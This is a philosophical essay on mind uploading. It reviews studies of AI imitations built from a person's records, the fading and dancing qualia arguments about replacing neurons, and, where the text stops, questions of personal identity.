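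When the AI and a friend both imitated the author, interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When the AI competed against the author, they correctly chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so it is unclear whether the AI is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author.

The interviews afterwards are more informative. Friends said the imitation overused his emojis and repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format three times. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back, though he would have. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI was given the same exchange but didn't make the connection. The instructions, which discouraged straying from the topic, may explain some of this, and Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model.

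How convincing an imitation seems depends heavily on who judges it. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several imitations of a volunteer, built from ten years of private messages. People ranked the imitations' replies and the volunteer's own by how likely each was to be genuine. Five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer ranked the best imitation above the real replies, while seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies higher. In *IMPersona* (Wellyanto and colleagues, 2025), people chatted for three minutes with an imitation of someone they knew, and the best system reached a pass rate of only 44.4%. A grandchild born after Ruth's death might be satisfied with an imitation that Ruth's sister would reject in minutes.

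Guo and colleagues also found that the method affects which traits carry over. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval was better at opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best. Adding older messages improved the match with the volunteer's wording up to about eight years back. Adding messages older than that made the match slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing them.

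### Predicting what a person would answer

Researchers usually test these imitations, which they call "digital twins", with questionnaires. The best-known early study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The first version of the study reported that the model's predictions matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

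A revised version of the study, which uses the newer Claude Opus 5.5, shows why that score does not amount to most of a person. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, which would score about 75% on the 2024 measure without using any information about the individual. Simulations based only on demographic facts did hardly better, at 60.4%. Combining interviews with other survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from 59.3% to 79.5%.

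The gain disappeared when participants played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The simulation, which drew on what people had said about themselves, had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games.

Another group, led by Olivier Toubia at Columbia University, built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. An initial test put their relative accuracy at 88%. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as

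accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, one with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one with everything scored 0.748. The full twins were better at showing who would answer higher or lower than whom, but the average correlation was still only 0.20.

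Peng and colleagues describe five systematic distortions:

- The twins differed from one another less than the people did.
- They leaned on demographic stereotypes.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- They were more trusting of both people and technology.
- They were too rational and too well informed.

Rebuilding a person from records can also add understanding the person never had, which is an unusual problem for a partial upload. If Ruth never understood the fees on her bank account, a faithful copy should not understand them either.

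In their revised study, Park and colleagues found that combining interviews with surveys roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, including the lack of variety. The exception was excessive rationality in the games.

### Where individuality is hiding

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why twins can score well and still miss the person. They split each answer into four parts:

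answer = m + a + b + e

Here m is the average person's answer to that question, and a is how far this person tends to be above or below average across all questions. b is this person's lasting departure from the average on this question in particular, and e is noise that changes if the person answers again. Someone who likes jazz more than most people do, and dislikes coriander more than most, has a high b for the jazz question and a low b for the coriander question.

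The data came from people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After removing m, 6.4% of the remaining variation came from a, 54.8% from b and 38.8% from noise. The language model recovered about a third of a but only a tenth of b, the largest part of what distinguishes one person from another. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of b, so much of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

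Richer descriptions and other models helped little. Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins vary almost as much as real people, yet they recovered even less of b. The differences among the twins did not match the differences among the people they modeled.

This result seems at odds with Park's, but the two studies used different questions. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that the model did far better on questions about policies than on other questions, where it recovered almost none of b. So an imitation of Ruth would probably predict her vote better than her taste in food, unless she wrote about food.

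Ordinary writing may be a poorer source than a long interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, more text did not reliably help, and the models did worst with people whose traits were extreme. The study used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

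### The memory nobody wrote down

In Zanichelli and colleagues' diary example, a model invents a childhood memory. They attribute this to an information bottleneck, since many different brains could have written the same diary. The diary doesn't contain enough information to determine which one did, so a better model would not prevent the error.

The argument takes only a line of mathematics. Let x and y be two possible brains, r the process by which a life leaves records, and B any method of building an imitation from them. If

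r(x) = r(y), then B(r(x)) = B(r(y))

If two brains would have left the same records, the method builds the same imitation for both, so the imitation must be wrong about at least one of them wherever they differ. Suppose Ruth was locked out in the snow as a child and never mentioned it. If a Ruth without that memory would have written the same letters, no AI can tell from the letters which Ruth it is rebuilding. Using a more capable AI improves B but leaves r unchanged.

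*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) applies similar reasoning to conversation. A reply can seem human and still fit several contradictory biographies. Even a detailed profile is not enough if it omits the evidence that would show which biography is correct.

Letters also hold far less information than a brain. A million words come to about six million characters, far fewer than the synapses in a single cubic millimetre of human cortex. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of the brain's wiring is common to all people, but Ruth's private memories are not part of what people share.

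Software engineers usually call such inventions hallucinations. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) describes using AI to draft a book of 366 first-person anecdotes about her own life, one for each day of the year. An audit against her memoirs, talks and other records confirmed only 12 of the scenes. The models had received only a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. When they also received excerpts from her own writings, 83.3% of the scenes still failed the check.

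"Failed" here means only that no record confirmed the scene, so some of these scenes may have happened. An AI did the rating, and independent raters agreed much better on whether the records confirmed a scene than on how it had failed. Still, the records contradicted 19 of the original entries. Most of the others put real employers, cities and people into scenes that the records didn't support. Relatives would have trouble spotting such stories because the setting is right.

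Builders can train a model to invent less. *MusicTwins* (2026), which imitates people's responses to music, does this with questions that a person's records do not cover, such as when they first heard a certain piece. It pairs each question with a short refusal in the person's voice. This reduces false claims but does not recover missing memories. If Ruth's imitation says it cannot recall being locked out in the snow, it still lacks a memory that Ruth had.

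### The case for reconstruction

Almond (2006) proposed simulating a brain inferred from a person's records, a more ambitious method than imitating their words. A computer would search possible human brains for one consistent with everything known about the person, including school reports, bank statements, letters and, ideally, a diary, and then simulate it. Almond accepts that the resulting mind would not be identical to the original. But he argues that with enough detail a rational person might regard their identity as having been copied "to a significant degree", and might choose this "indirect mind uploading" as a way to continue after death.

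Unlike a language model, Almond's simulated brain would have the inner workings of a human mind. But many different brains would fit the records, and the computer would have to pick one. That brain would remember a complete childhood as vividly as anyone does, but most of those memories would be false.

Chalmers gives a reason to expect fewer brains to fit a person's records. All human brains share a basic structure, so a superintelligent AI might work out a good deal about a particular brain even from limited records. Genetic material and the testimony of friends would narrow the search further. Only brains that a human being could actually have had need to be considered, and fewer of these would leave identical records. A hidden fact such as Ruth's night in the snow might also have left a trace, for example by making her unusually strict about locking doors. But this helps only where such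 a trace exists, and an AI would still have to distinguish it from the effects of many other possible causes.

Chalmers also asks whether a functional isomorph of Einstein, rebuilt from records, would be Einstein. On the optimistic view, it would be like Einstein waking from a long coma. On the pessimistic view, it would be at best a copy. Both views assume the reconstruction succeeded. Chalmers plans to keep writing about uploading in the hope that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

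The futurist and biotech executive Martine Rothblatt has done most to popularise the idea. She calls a person's digital records a "mindfile", which software she calls "mindware" would turn into a "mindclone", a conscious digital version of the person. In a 2009 essay published by the IEET, a technology think tank, she wrote that souls would now be able to outlast bodies on earth as well as in religion. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an article from *MIT Technology Review*, lists mindclones as "available in unconscious formats". None of the fidelity tests described here measures consciousness, so higher scores would not by themselves show that a mindclone is conscious.

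### Coarse copies in other people

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), written partly in response to the death of his wife, Carol, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that a little of a person can survive without any computer, in the brains of people close to them. He holds that a self is an abstract pattern in a brain, not the brain itself. People who live together for years absorb much of each other's way of seeing things, so each brain comes to host a coarse-grained copy of the other person's pattern. In his view, when one of them dies, that copy continues in the other until the survivor dies too.

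If Hofstadter is right, a digital imitation could also carry a little of someone, and perhaps more than a friend does. In the imitation game, a computer's imitation of the author beat a friend's in 7 rounds of 10. But the game tested how well friends could type like the author. Someone can be bad at that and still know how he saw the world, just as a widow who can't impersonate her husband may know at once what he would have found funny.

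Hofstadter's copy of Carol also has an advantage that a language model may lack, because her outlook, as he describes it, works within a mind that can itself grieve, love and be amused. Whether a language model has anything comparable is a question about consciousness. A weakness of his view is that it is hard to say what would count against it. Anyone who knows a person well can predict some of their reactions, and we can call this knowledge of the person without adding that part of the person is present in whoever knows them.

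### What carries over

| Aspect of the person | How well present imitations preserve it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Well, though often exaggerated | Strangers accept it; friends notice the repetition |
| Opinions close to the records | Fairly well | 72.8% accuracy, against 79.5% for people repeating their own answers |
| Recorded facts | Unreliably | The imitation missed the New Orleans trip, and most of Renze's scenes failed even with her writings supplied |
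| Particular likes and dislikes outside the records | Poorly | The model recovered about a tenth of the stable differences |
| Choices with money at stake | No better than the average person's choice | Economic games |
| Unrecorded memories | Not at all | Nothing in the records distinguishes a true memory from an invented one |
| The causes of character | Not at all by design | The model learns what the person wrote, not what made them write it |

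An imitation built from records can reproduce a trait without the reasons behind it. Suppose Ruth was patient with slow readers because she had been one herself. An imitation can learn from her letters that she was patient, and it will probably sound patient with a struggling child. But Ruth might have lost patience with a clever pupil who pretended to struggle, because he was making light of something that had hurt her. The imitation would treat that pupil as a patient teacher generally would, unless her letters happened to explain where her patience came from.

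### Part of a person, or a portrait?

The best argument that an imitation of Ruth contains part of her is that it answers questions nobody asked her, and its answers depend on hers. A painting only shows how she looked on one afternoon. If she had come to oppose school uniforms, her letters would have been different, and so would the imitation's answers about uniforms. For a functionalist, if something in the system leads it to defend her view, with her reasons, against objections she never heard, that something is arguably her belief. The missing memories do not refute this, since nobody concluded from H.M.'s amnesia that none of him was left.

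The best argument for calling the reconstruction a portrait compares the language model with a biographer who reads every word Ruth wrote and learns to answer for her so well that her friends are fooled. When the biographer says "I have always hated school uniforms", he need not hate uniforms himself, only believe that Ruth did, and he can play someone else the next day. A prompted language model is in much the same position, since its description of Ruth can be replaced with one of her neighbour. The opinions the biographer voices also come from Ruth, and a portrait is causally linked to its subject too, so a causal link to the original is not enough to make the model more than a portrait.

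Hofstadter could accept the comparison and reply that a biographer who knew Ruth that well really would carry a faint copy of her. So the disagreement is about whether representing someone's outlook in enough detail ever amounts to having that outlook.

Present imitations are more accurately called portraits. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating. This may change, since Park's best simulations agreed more with the person than with the generic model. Fine-tuning also weakens the comparison to a biographer, because it makes the person's patterns part of the model itself. The argument would be far weaker against Almond's reconstructed brain, in which a dislike of school uniforms would play the same role as it did in Ruth. There might be a good case that this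 brain was partly her, to whatever extent survival comes in degrees, even though it would sincerely remember a childhood that nobody had lived.

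## Whether consciousness persists as neurons are replaced

A reconstruction of Ruth might defend her views on school uniforms without feeling anything. Likewise, a device in her living brain might do a region's work without supporting the experiences that went with it. Philosophers usually examine this possibility by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one at a time. The process starts with someone who is certainly conscious, and each step looks too small to matter.

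### The fading qualia argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of bright red or the throb of a headache. In his 1995 paper, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in red and yellow. He then imagines Robot, a functional isomorph of himself with silicon chips in place of neurons. To show that Robot is conscious, he assumes the opposite and looks for implausible consequences:

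1. Suppose that Robot has no experiences, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. A long series of cases links Chalmers to Robot. Each has one more chip than the one before, and all of them are functional isomorphs of Chalmers.
3. Chalmers is conscious and Robot is not, so consciousness must either vanish suddenly somewhere in the series or fade gradually.
4. Consciousness would not vanish suddenly.
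5. If it faded, some systems in the middle would be conscious, rational and in perfect working order, yet wrong about nearly everything they experienced.
6. Such systems are too implausible to accept.
7. So Robot is conscious after all.

If consciousness could vanish suddenly as neurons are replaced, engineers could switch a whole field of experience off and on by swapping one neuron for a chip and back. They could also replace that neuron a few molecules at a time, and then replacing just a few molecules would switch off the whole field. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a jump like that.

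Chalmers argues against gradual fading by imagining Joe, who is halfway between Chalmers himself and Robot. Joe exclaims about the bright uniforms, as Chalmers would, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble, and his headache is only a very mild twinge. He cannot discover his mistake, because noticing it would require some change in his processing, and his processing matches Chalmers's exactly.

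When people fall asleep, their alertness fades along with their experience, and they stop believing that they are wide awake. Joe's experience, by contrast, would fade while his abilities stayed the same. Chalmers accepts that Joe is logically possible and does not claim to have a proof, but he thinks it far more likely that rational beings can generally judge their own experiences correctly.

Chalmers's argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain should be a heap too. Chalmers replies that the puzzle works by ignoring the cases in between, whereas his argument considers them and rejects them because Joe would be massively wrong about his own experience.

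The argument does not depend on silicon either. If tiny people replaced the neurons one at a time, the same steps would show that a suitably organised crowd was conscious. The philosopher Ned Block had earlier used a crowd the size of China's population as a reason to doubt functionalism. Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons seems just as unlikely to produce consciousness, and he makes a similar point about chips in *Response to Searle*.

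### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the experience noticeably. Suppose surgeons install the chips from that step in his head as a backup circuit, with a switch that transfers control between the neurons and the chips. As they flip the switch back and forth, the apple on his desk should look red, then blue, then red again. Yet he would notice nothing, because the rest of his brain would receive the same signals throughout.

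Chalmers limits each step to a tenth of the brain because replacing half of it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He also argues that the molecules in a living brain change constantly, so if such changes could alter experience without affecting function, our own qualia might already be changing without our noticing. He first considered this dancing qualia argument the more powerful of the two, but Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that he now prefers the fading qualia argument about Joe.

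Chalmers uses this reasoning to argue that people with hybrid brains would be fully conscious, as long as the new parts were functional duplicates of the old. If he is wrong, some of them would lose all experience after one more tiny operation, or would have badly degraded experience while insisting that nothing had changed. He predicts that few people will believe either story once their friends and relatives have such devices and behave normally. That may well be true, but their disbelief would be weak evidence about consciousness, since people with functional duplicates would behave normally whether or not they felt anything.

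### Searle's three patients

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle describes a patient who is going blind as the brain deteriorates. Doctors put silicon chips into the visual cortex and add more as the deterioration spreads, until only silicon is left. Dennett's *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993) quotes the three outcomes Searle considers.

In one, the patient's mental life continues as before. Searle calls this logically possible but "empirically absurd".

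In another, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays the same, so they seem to be doing well when they are slowly dying. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that they are blind, but hears their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me."

In the remaining outcome, the patient's mind is intact but their body is paralysed, and the doctors give them up for dead.

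Chalmers has a good reply to Searle's story of the horrified patient. Horror and a wish to cry out would have to show up somewhere in the patient's brain. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle surely does not think that the silicon is horrified. If experience shrank, the patient would therefore not know it, and would be like Joe, who is calm and mistaken about his own experience.

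Dennett suggests that the voice might belong to a second consciousness, supported by the chips, that shares the patient's name, memories and skills. Searle asks readers to imagine the case from the patient's point of view, but the patient could not detect this second mind, and neither could the doctors. Counting minds is hard even in brains made entirely of living tissue, as the continuing dispute over split-brain patients shows.

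### Is Joe malfunctioning?

Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, so people can be massively wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these people's reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block replies that Joe has a pathology too, because his introspection, the process by which he judges his own experience, is failing completely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organisation is normal. Block objects that this definition of health assumes the point in dispute, that only functional organisation matters.

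Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, explains why Joe's mistake would not be surprising. Suppose, for simplicity, that the brain has an introspection module that checks the visual areas for an experience of red. If chips have replaced the visual areas, the module receives exactly the signal it would have received from living tissue, so it produces the same result whether or not there is any experience. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight would call a red tree green if a device between them and the tree turned the red light green. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is probably much messier, but the point does not depend on there being a single module.

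Schwitzgebel also doubts that the argument can persuade the people it is for, who suspect that Robot's claims to be conscious are false. The system next to Robot in the series differs from it by one neuron, and there is no obvious place in the series where the claims become trustworthy. A doubter could extend their trust in Chalmers down the series, but could also extend their distrust of Robot up it.

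Chalmers could reply that he relies on a general regularity, that rational conscious beings can judge their own experiences, rather than on Joe's reports. This reply only partly succeeds, because everyone whose case supports the regularity has a brain made of living neurons. In such brains the material and the organisation have always occurred together, so the evidence cannot establish which of them keeps people's judgements accurate.

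The remaining argument is that treating Chalmers, Joe and Robot alike is simpler. Schwitzgebel grants this, and accepts a similar conclusion for another reason. If the universe contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, it would be remarkable luck for humans to be among the few with the right material for consciousness.

### Borderline consciousness

Mogensen looks for an alternative to both sudden loss and gradual fading. He numbers the series X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, where X₁ is the original person and Xₙ is Robot. Let E be the vivid experience of the basketball game. A biological theorist might hold that E is identical to N, a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain, much as water is H₂O. As the chips accumulate, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity.

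He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but the statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

Likewise, the early members of the series definitely have E and the late ones definitely have no experience. The middle ones definitely have no experience other than E, and it is indeterminate whether they have E. On theories of vagueness that allow statements to be neither true nor false, there is no number i for which it is true that Xᵢ has E and Xᵢ₊₁ lacks it. So nothing vanishes suddenly, and nobody is wrong about seeing a faded pink, because nobody ever sees one.

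Some philosophers think every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. They would have to say that replacing a single neuron does end the experience. Mogensen suggests this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left.

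The order of replacement raises another problem. Suppose surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. If the remaining living neurons support hearing, smell and pain on their own, Joe would be blind without knowing it, and the original problem would return. Mogensen avoids this by assuming holism, the view that a part of the brain's activity is conscious only as part of a larger whole. When a person goes blind after a stroke, their brain activity as a whole contains no visual information, so they clearly have the rest of their experiences without sight. Joe's chips still contribute visual information to the whole, so either he has the complete experience or it is indeterminate whether he has any experience.

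Rejecting holism may not help critics of biological theories. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity within the visual areas is enough for visual experience. If he is right, a healthy person might have experiences that never reach introspection, and the claim that rational beings can judge their own experiences would be in doubt anyway. Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations.

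Mogensen's position implies that consciousness could have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. He replies that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, and that it seems incredible that experience began at one particular step. His argument shows that a biological theory can be reconciled with the replacement story, but it is not evidence that such a theory is true.

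### Sudden loss and smaller quantities

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) defend sudden loss with an equation that Mogensen discusses:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is the vividness of experience, and L depends on the number of active neurons. H can stay steady at a nonzero value only if H⁴ − H² = L, which requires L to be at least −1/4. If L falls just below that, H drops from about 0.7 to zero, so a tiny change in the brain could end a vivid experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows such an equation. H would also pass through every value between 0.7 and zero, however quickly it fell.

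Bostrom (2006) proposes in *Quantity of experience* that the amount of experience could fall while its quality stayed the same. He argues that two computers running the same conscious program would have two experiences, just as two people in identical pain involve more pain than one. He then imagines a computer with unreliable parts, such as a logic gate that gives the right output 99% of the time, that by luck completes a run without error. Reliable parts would produce one experience, and purely random parts that happened to give the same outputs would produce none. Since a sharp boundary between these cases seems arbitrary, he concludes that a run could produce 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no different from a whole one.

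On this view, Joe might see the uniforms in their full brightness but have a smaller quantity of that experience. Mogensen objects that if the quality never changes, either Robot has the experience too or the experience vanishes suddenly at the last step. Bostrom could answer that, if each neuron counts equally, the last step removes less than a ten-billionth of an experience.

A bigger weakness is that Bostrom gets his fractions from unreliable parts, whereas the chips in Chalmers's story are perfectly reliable. He also assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. So he describes a way experience could fade unnoticed, but gives no reason to expect that replacing neurons with silicon would make it fade. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for Chalmers's conclusion.

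### Twin Tononi

Some scientists accept that experience would fade. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system's level of consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when the parts of a system affect one another so much that the whole generates more information than the parts do separately. The brain's dense feedback connections give it a high Φ. An ordinary computer has a very low Φ whatever program it runs, because each transistor depends on only a few others. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore hold that even a perfect digital simulation of a brain would experience nothing.

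Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines tiny robots that secretly move Tononi's neurons, and the connections between them, into an outside computer. This Twin Tononi still defends his theory and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan in which his biological neurons are idle. He has to reject the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory, because Tononi and Koch describe their own consciousness as the one thing they are certain of, and Twin Tononi would be just as sure of his.

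Shanahan then supposes that scientists torture Twin Tononi and afterwards switch his living neurons back on. The restored Tononi remembers agony, although according to his theory nobody felt any. Shanahan thinks that no supporter of the theory in Tononi's position would agree to go through it again for $10,000, even if the scientists first erased the memory. But refusing would not show that they disbelieved the theory, because someone who was 95% sure of it might still think $10,000 was far too little for a one-in-twenty chance of real torture.

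Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Twin Tononi has hardly any Φ, but he says "I am conscious" because of the same chain of causes that leads the real Tononi to say it. So a high Φ plays no part in why people claim to be conscious, even though, according to the theory, it makes them conscious. The same problem faces any theory on which consciousness depends on something that makes no difference to function.

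Under integrated information theory, whether experience survives also depends on how the hybrid brain is built. Chips with physical feedback between them might keep Φ high, which is why Shanahan's robots have to move the connections as well as the cells. A chip inside the skull might therefore preserve experience where nanotransfer to an outside computer would remove it, even though the two patients would behave identically.

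### Can anything else do what a neuron does?

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016) and Rosa Cao (2022) question whether artificial duplicates of neurons are physically possible. A neuron passes on electrical signals, but it also uses energy, responds to chemicals diffusing past it, exchanges signals with nearby blood vessels and changes as it ages. The more of this activity counts as part of its function, the fewer materials could perform that function.

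In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) argues that consciousness is a mortal computation because it depends on a constant supply of energy, belongs to one particular system and decays with that system. A mortal computation cannot be separated from its hardware and ends when the hardware fails. Wang argues that a chip might match a neuron's electrical responses for a while, but not its long-term regulation or the way it deteriorates. In his view, ordinary turnover in the brain does not end consciousness because the brain maintains and repairs itself, whereas engineers who install chips replace that process from outside.

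These parallels do not show that consciousness requires living tissue, because chips also use energy and wear out. If a chip learned its settings through its own physical quirks, its computation might be mortal too.

Chalmers concludes only that if a functional isomorph of a brain exists, it has the same experiences as the brain. As Mogensen notes, this conclusion would hold even if Godfrey-Smith and Cao were right. But if nothing except neurons can do what neurons do, it gives no reason to think that silicon replacements would preserve experience. Chalmers adds that a merely technical obstacle, such as a lack of space for the chip, would not affect the conclusion.

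Chalmers requires chips to copy neurons only in enough detail to determine everything the person would be disposed to do. A chip that ignored much of a cell's chemistry might meet this standard for an afternoon, but probably not for thirty years, because slow chemical changes affect what people learn and want.

### Recordings and missing parts

In 2002 Mark Bishop used Chalmers's method to argue against him. Bishop imagined replacing Robot's chips, one at a time, with components that ignore their inputs and merely run through the states the chips would have gone through during the game. By Chalmers's reasoning, consciousness should neither vanish nor fade, so the finished system should be conscious even though it is little more than a recording. Chalmers replied that these replacements would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so it need not end up with false beliefs about its experiences.

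In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah finds this inadequate because engineers could leave the parts responsible for beliefs until last. He considers a simpler case in which they remove parts of a brain and feed the rest the exact signals the missing parts would have sent. Where a whole brain might add 23 and 45 to get 68, a partial brain might handle only the tens, adding 2_ and 4_ to get 6_, and still conclude that it had added two-digit numbers. Similarly, a brain with no visual system could believe it was seeing.

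Mallah, a functionalist, concludes that consciousness would become increasingly partial without the brain being able to detect the change. Chalmers could answer that a partial brain is damaged, and so is not a counterexample to his claim, which is about healthy minds. This reply would protect his argument, but it would not reassure someone whose device sent all the right signals and did little else.

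Suppose a future black-box device, built like the hippocampal prosthesis, replaced Ruth's visual cortex so well that every other region received its usual signals. Ruth would be functionally unchanged if the components that matter are whole regions, but not if they are single neurons. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and allows that a coarser level might be too. If whole regions are too coarse, Ruth could be like Mallah's partial brain, sincerely describing a view she no longer sees.

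### Two proposed tests

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider suggests a "chip test" in which surgeons replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a silicon chip while the patient stays awake and reports any change. If part of the patient's experience disappears, and better chips do not restore it, silicon may be unable to support consciousness. If nothing changes, that is evidence that silicon can support it.

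David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) object that the test cannot settle the doubt that motivates it, because anyone who distrusts reports from a partly silicon brain will not accept the result, while anyone who trusts them hardly needs the test. Chalmers had already noted that the outcome of such an experiment is known in advance, since the subject will report that nothing has changed if the replacement is a perfect duplicate. He still thought the evidence would be hard to dispute.

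So if a patient reported a loss, the first conclusion would be that the chip had failed to copy what the tissue did. This makes the test more useful for finding flaws in a device than for deciding whether silicon can be conscious.

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one through the severed corpus callosum. Each hemisphere normally receives input from half of the visual field, yet people see a single scene. If the subject still saw a single scene, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious. The proposal is attractive partly because a sceptical scientist could be the subject.

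However, a perfect artificial hemisphere would send the living hemisphere the same signals whether or not the artificial one felt anything, so the subject would judge the scene complete in either case. Watanabe's supporters might answer that the corpus callosum carries too little information for the living hemisphere to construct the missing half by itself. But the subject could have the impression of a complete scene without experiencing every part of it, just as people rarely notice the blind spot in each eye. The test also assumes an answer to whether each hemisphere has its own experience, which split-brain research has not settled.

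### When function is lost as well

Chalmers dismisses Searle's paralysed patient as irrelevant because his own principle covers only systems that keep the original organisation. The principle therefore doesn't establish whether a partial upload that has lost some function is conscious.

A functionalist should expect experience to change along with function. If a device in Ruth's visual cortex could not distinguish red from green, she would stop experiencing the difference, and she would usually notice, because the rest of her brain would receive different signals. Her experience and function would change together, as they do when someone falls asleep, whereas Joe's experience fades while his function stays the same. She might fail to notice if the fault affected the processes by which she judges her own experience, or if the device went on sending normal signals about colours it had not processed.

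The paralysed patient is a realistic danger even if functionalism is true. A device that damaged only the route from Ruth's decisions to her muscles could leave her fully conscious but unable to say so. Doctors who relied on her behaviour would underestimate what she experienced.

Whether an incomplete emulation would be conscious depends largely on which function is missing. H.M. lost the ability to form lasting memories but remained conscious. A copy of Ruth that differed from her only in that its connections could not change would be almost a functional isomorph of her over a few minutes, so a functionalist has good reason to think that it would be conscious. It is much more doubtful that a copy without the brainstem and thalamus would be conscious, since the isolated cortex of children after hemispherotomy shows activity like that of deep sleep.

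| Case | What a functionalist should expect | What a biological theorist should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid brain with a perfect device | No change in experience | An unnoticed loss, or borderline consciousness if holism is true |
| Hybrid brain with an imperfect device | Losses that follow the lost function, which the person usually notices | The same hidden effect, as well as losses the person can notice |
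| Emulation that cannot form memories | Probably conscious, like a person with amnesia | No experience |
| Emulation without a brainstem or thalamus | Doubtful, perhaps like deep sleep | No experience |
| Reconstruction from records | It depends on the inner organisation, which the records do not determine | No experience |

According to biological theories of consciousness, a stand-alone digital copy would not be conscious, however many faculties it had. In a hybrid brain, the amount and location of the remaining living tissue would matter. If Lamme is right that experience depends on local activity, replacing the visual cortex would end visual experience, however good the device. If holism is true, the same operation might leave Ruth's experience intact, or make it indeterminate whether she had any.

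A biological theorist who thinks experience is local should therefore fear a perfect device more than a poor one. A patient with a poor device would complain that they could not see, and the doctors could remove it or try to repair the tissue. A patient with a perfect device would report seeing normally even if their visual experience were gone, so the doctors would have no reason to intervene.

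## Whether the result is the same person

Even if an upload of Ruth were conscious and experienced everything just as she would have, it could still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So having the right organisation does not make someone a particular person, though it may be enough for consciousness.

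### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

Suppose that technicians scan Dave's brain without harming it and start a conscious upload called DigiDave. The living man, BioDave, goes home to Dave's house and friends. It seems natural that the house belongs to BioDave and not to DigiDave, because BioDave is Dave. Chalmers builds an argument against uploading on this case:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
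2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The reasoning behind line 2 is that DigiDave's identity should not depend on what happens to another body in another room.

The opposing argument starts with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the tissue did. Let Daveₙ be the person after n months, so Dave₀ is the original.

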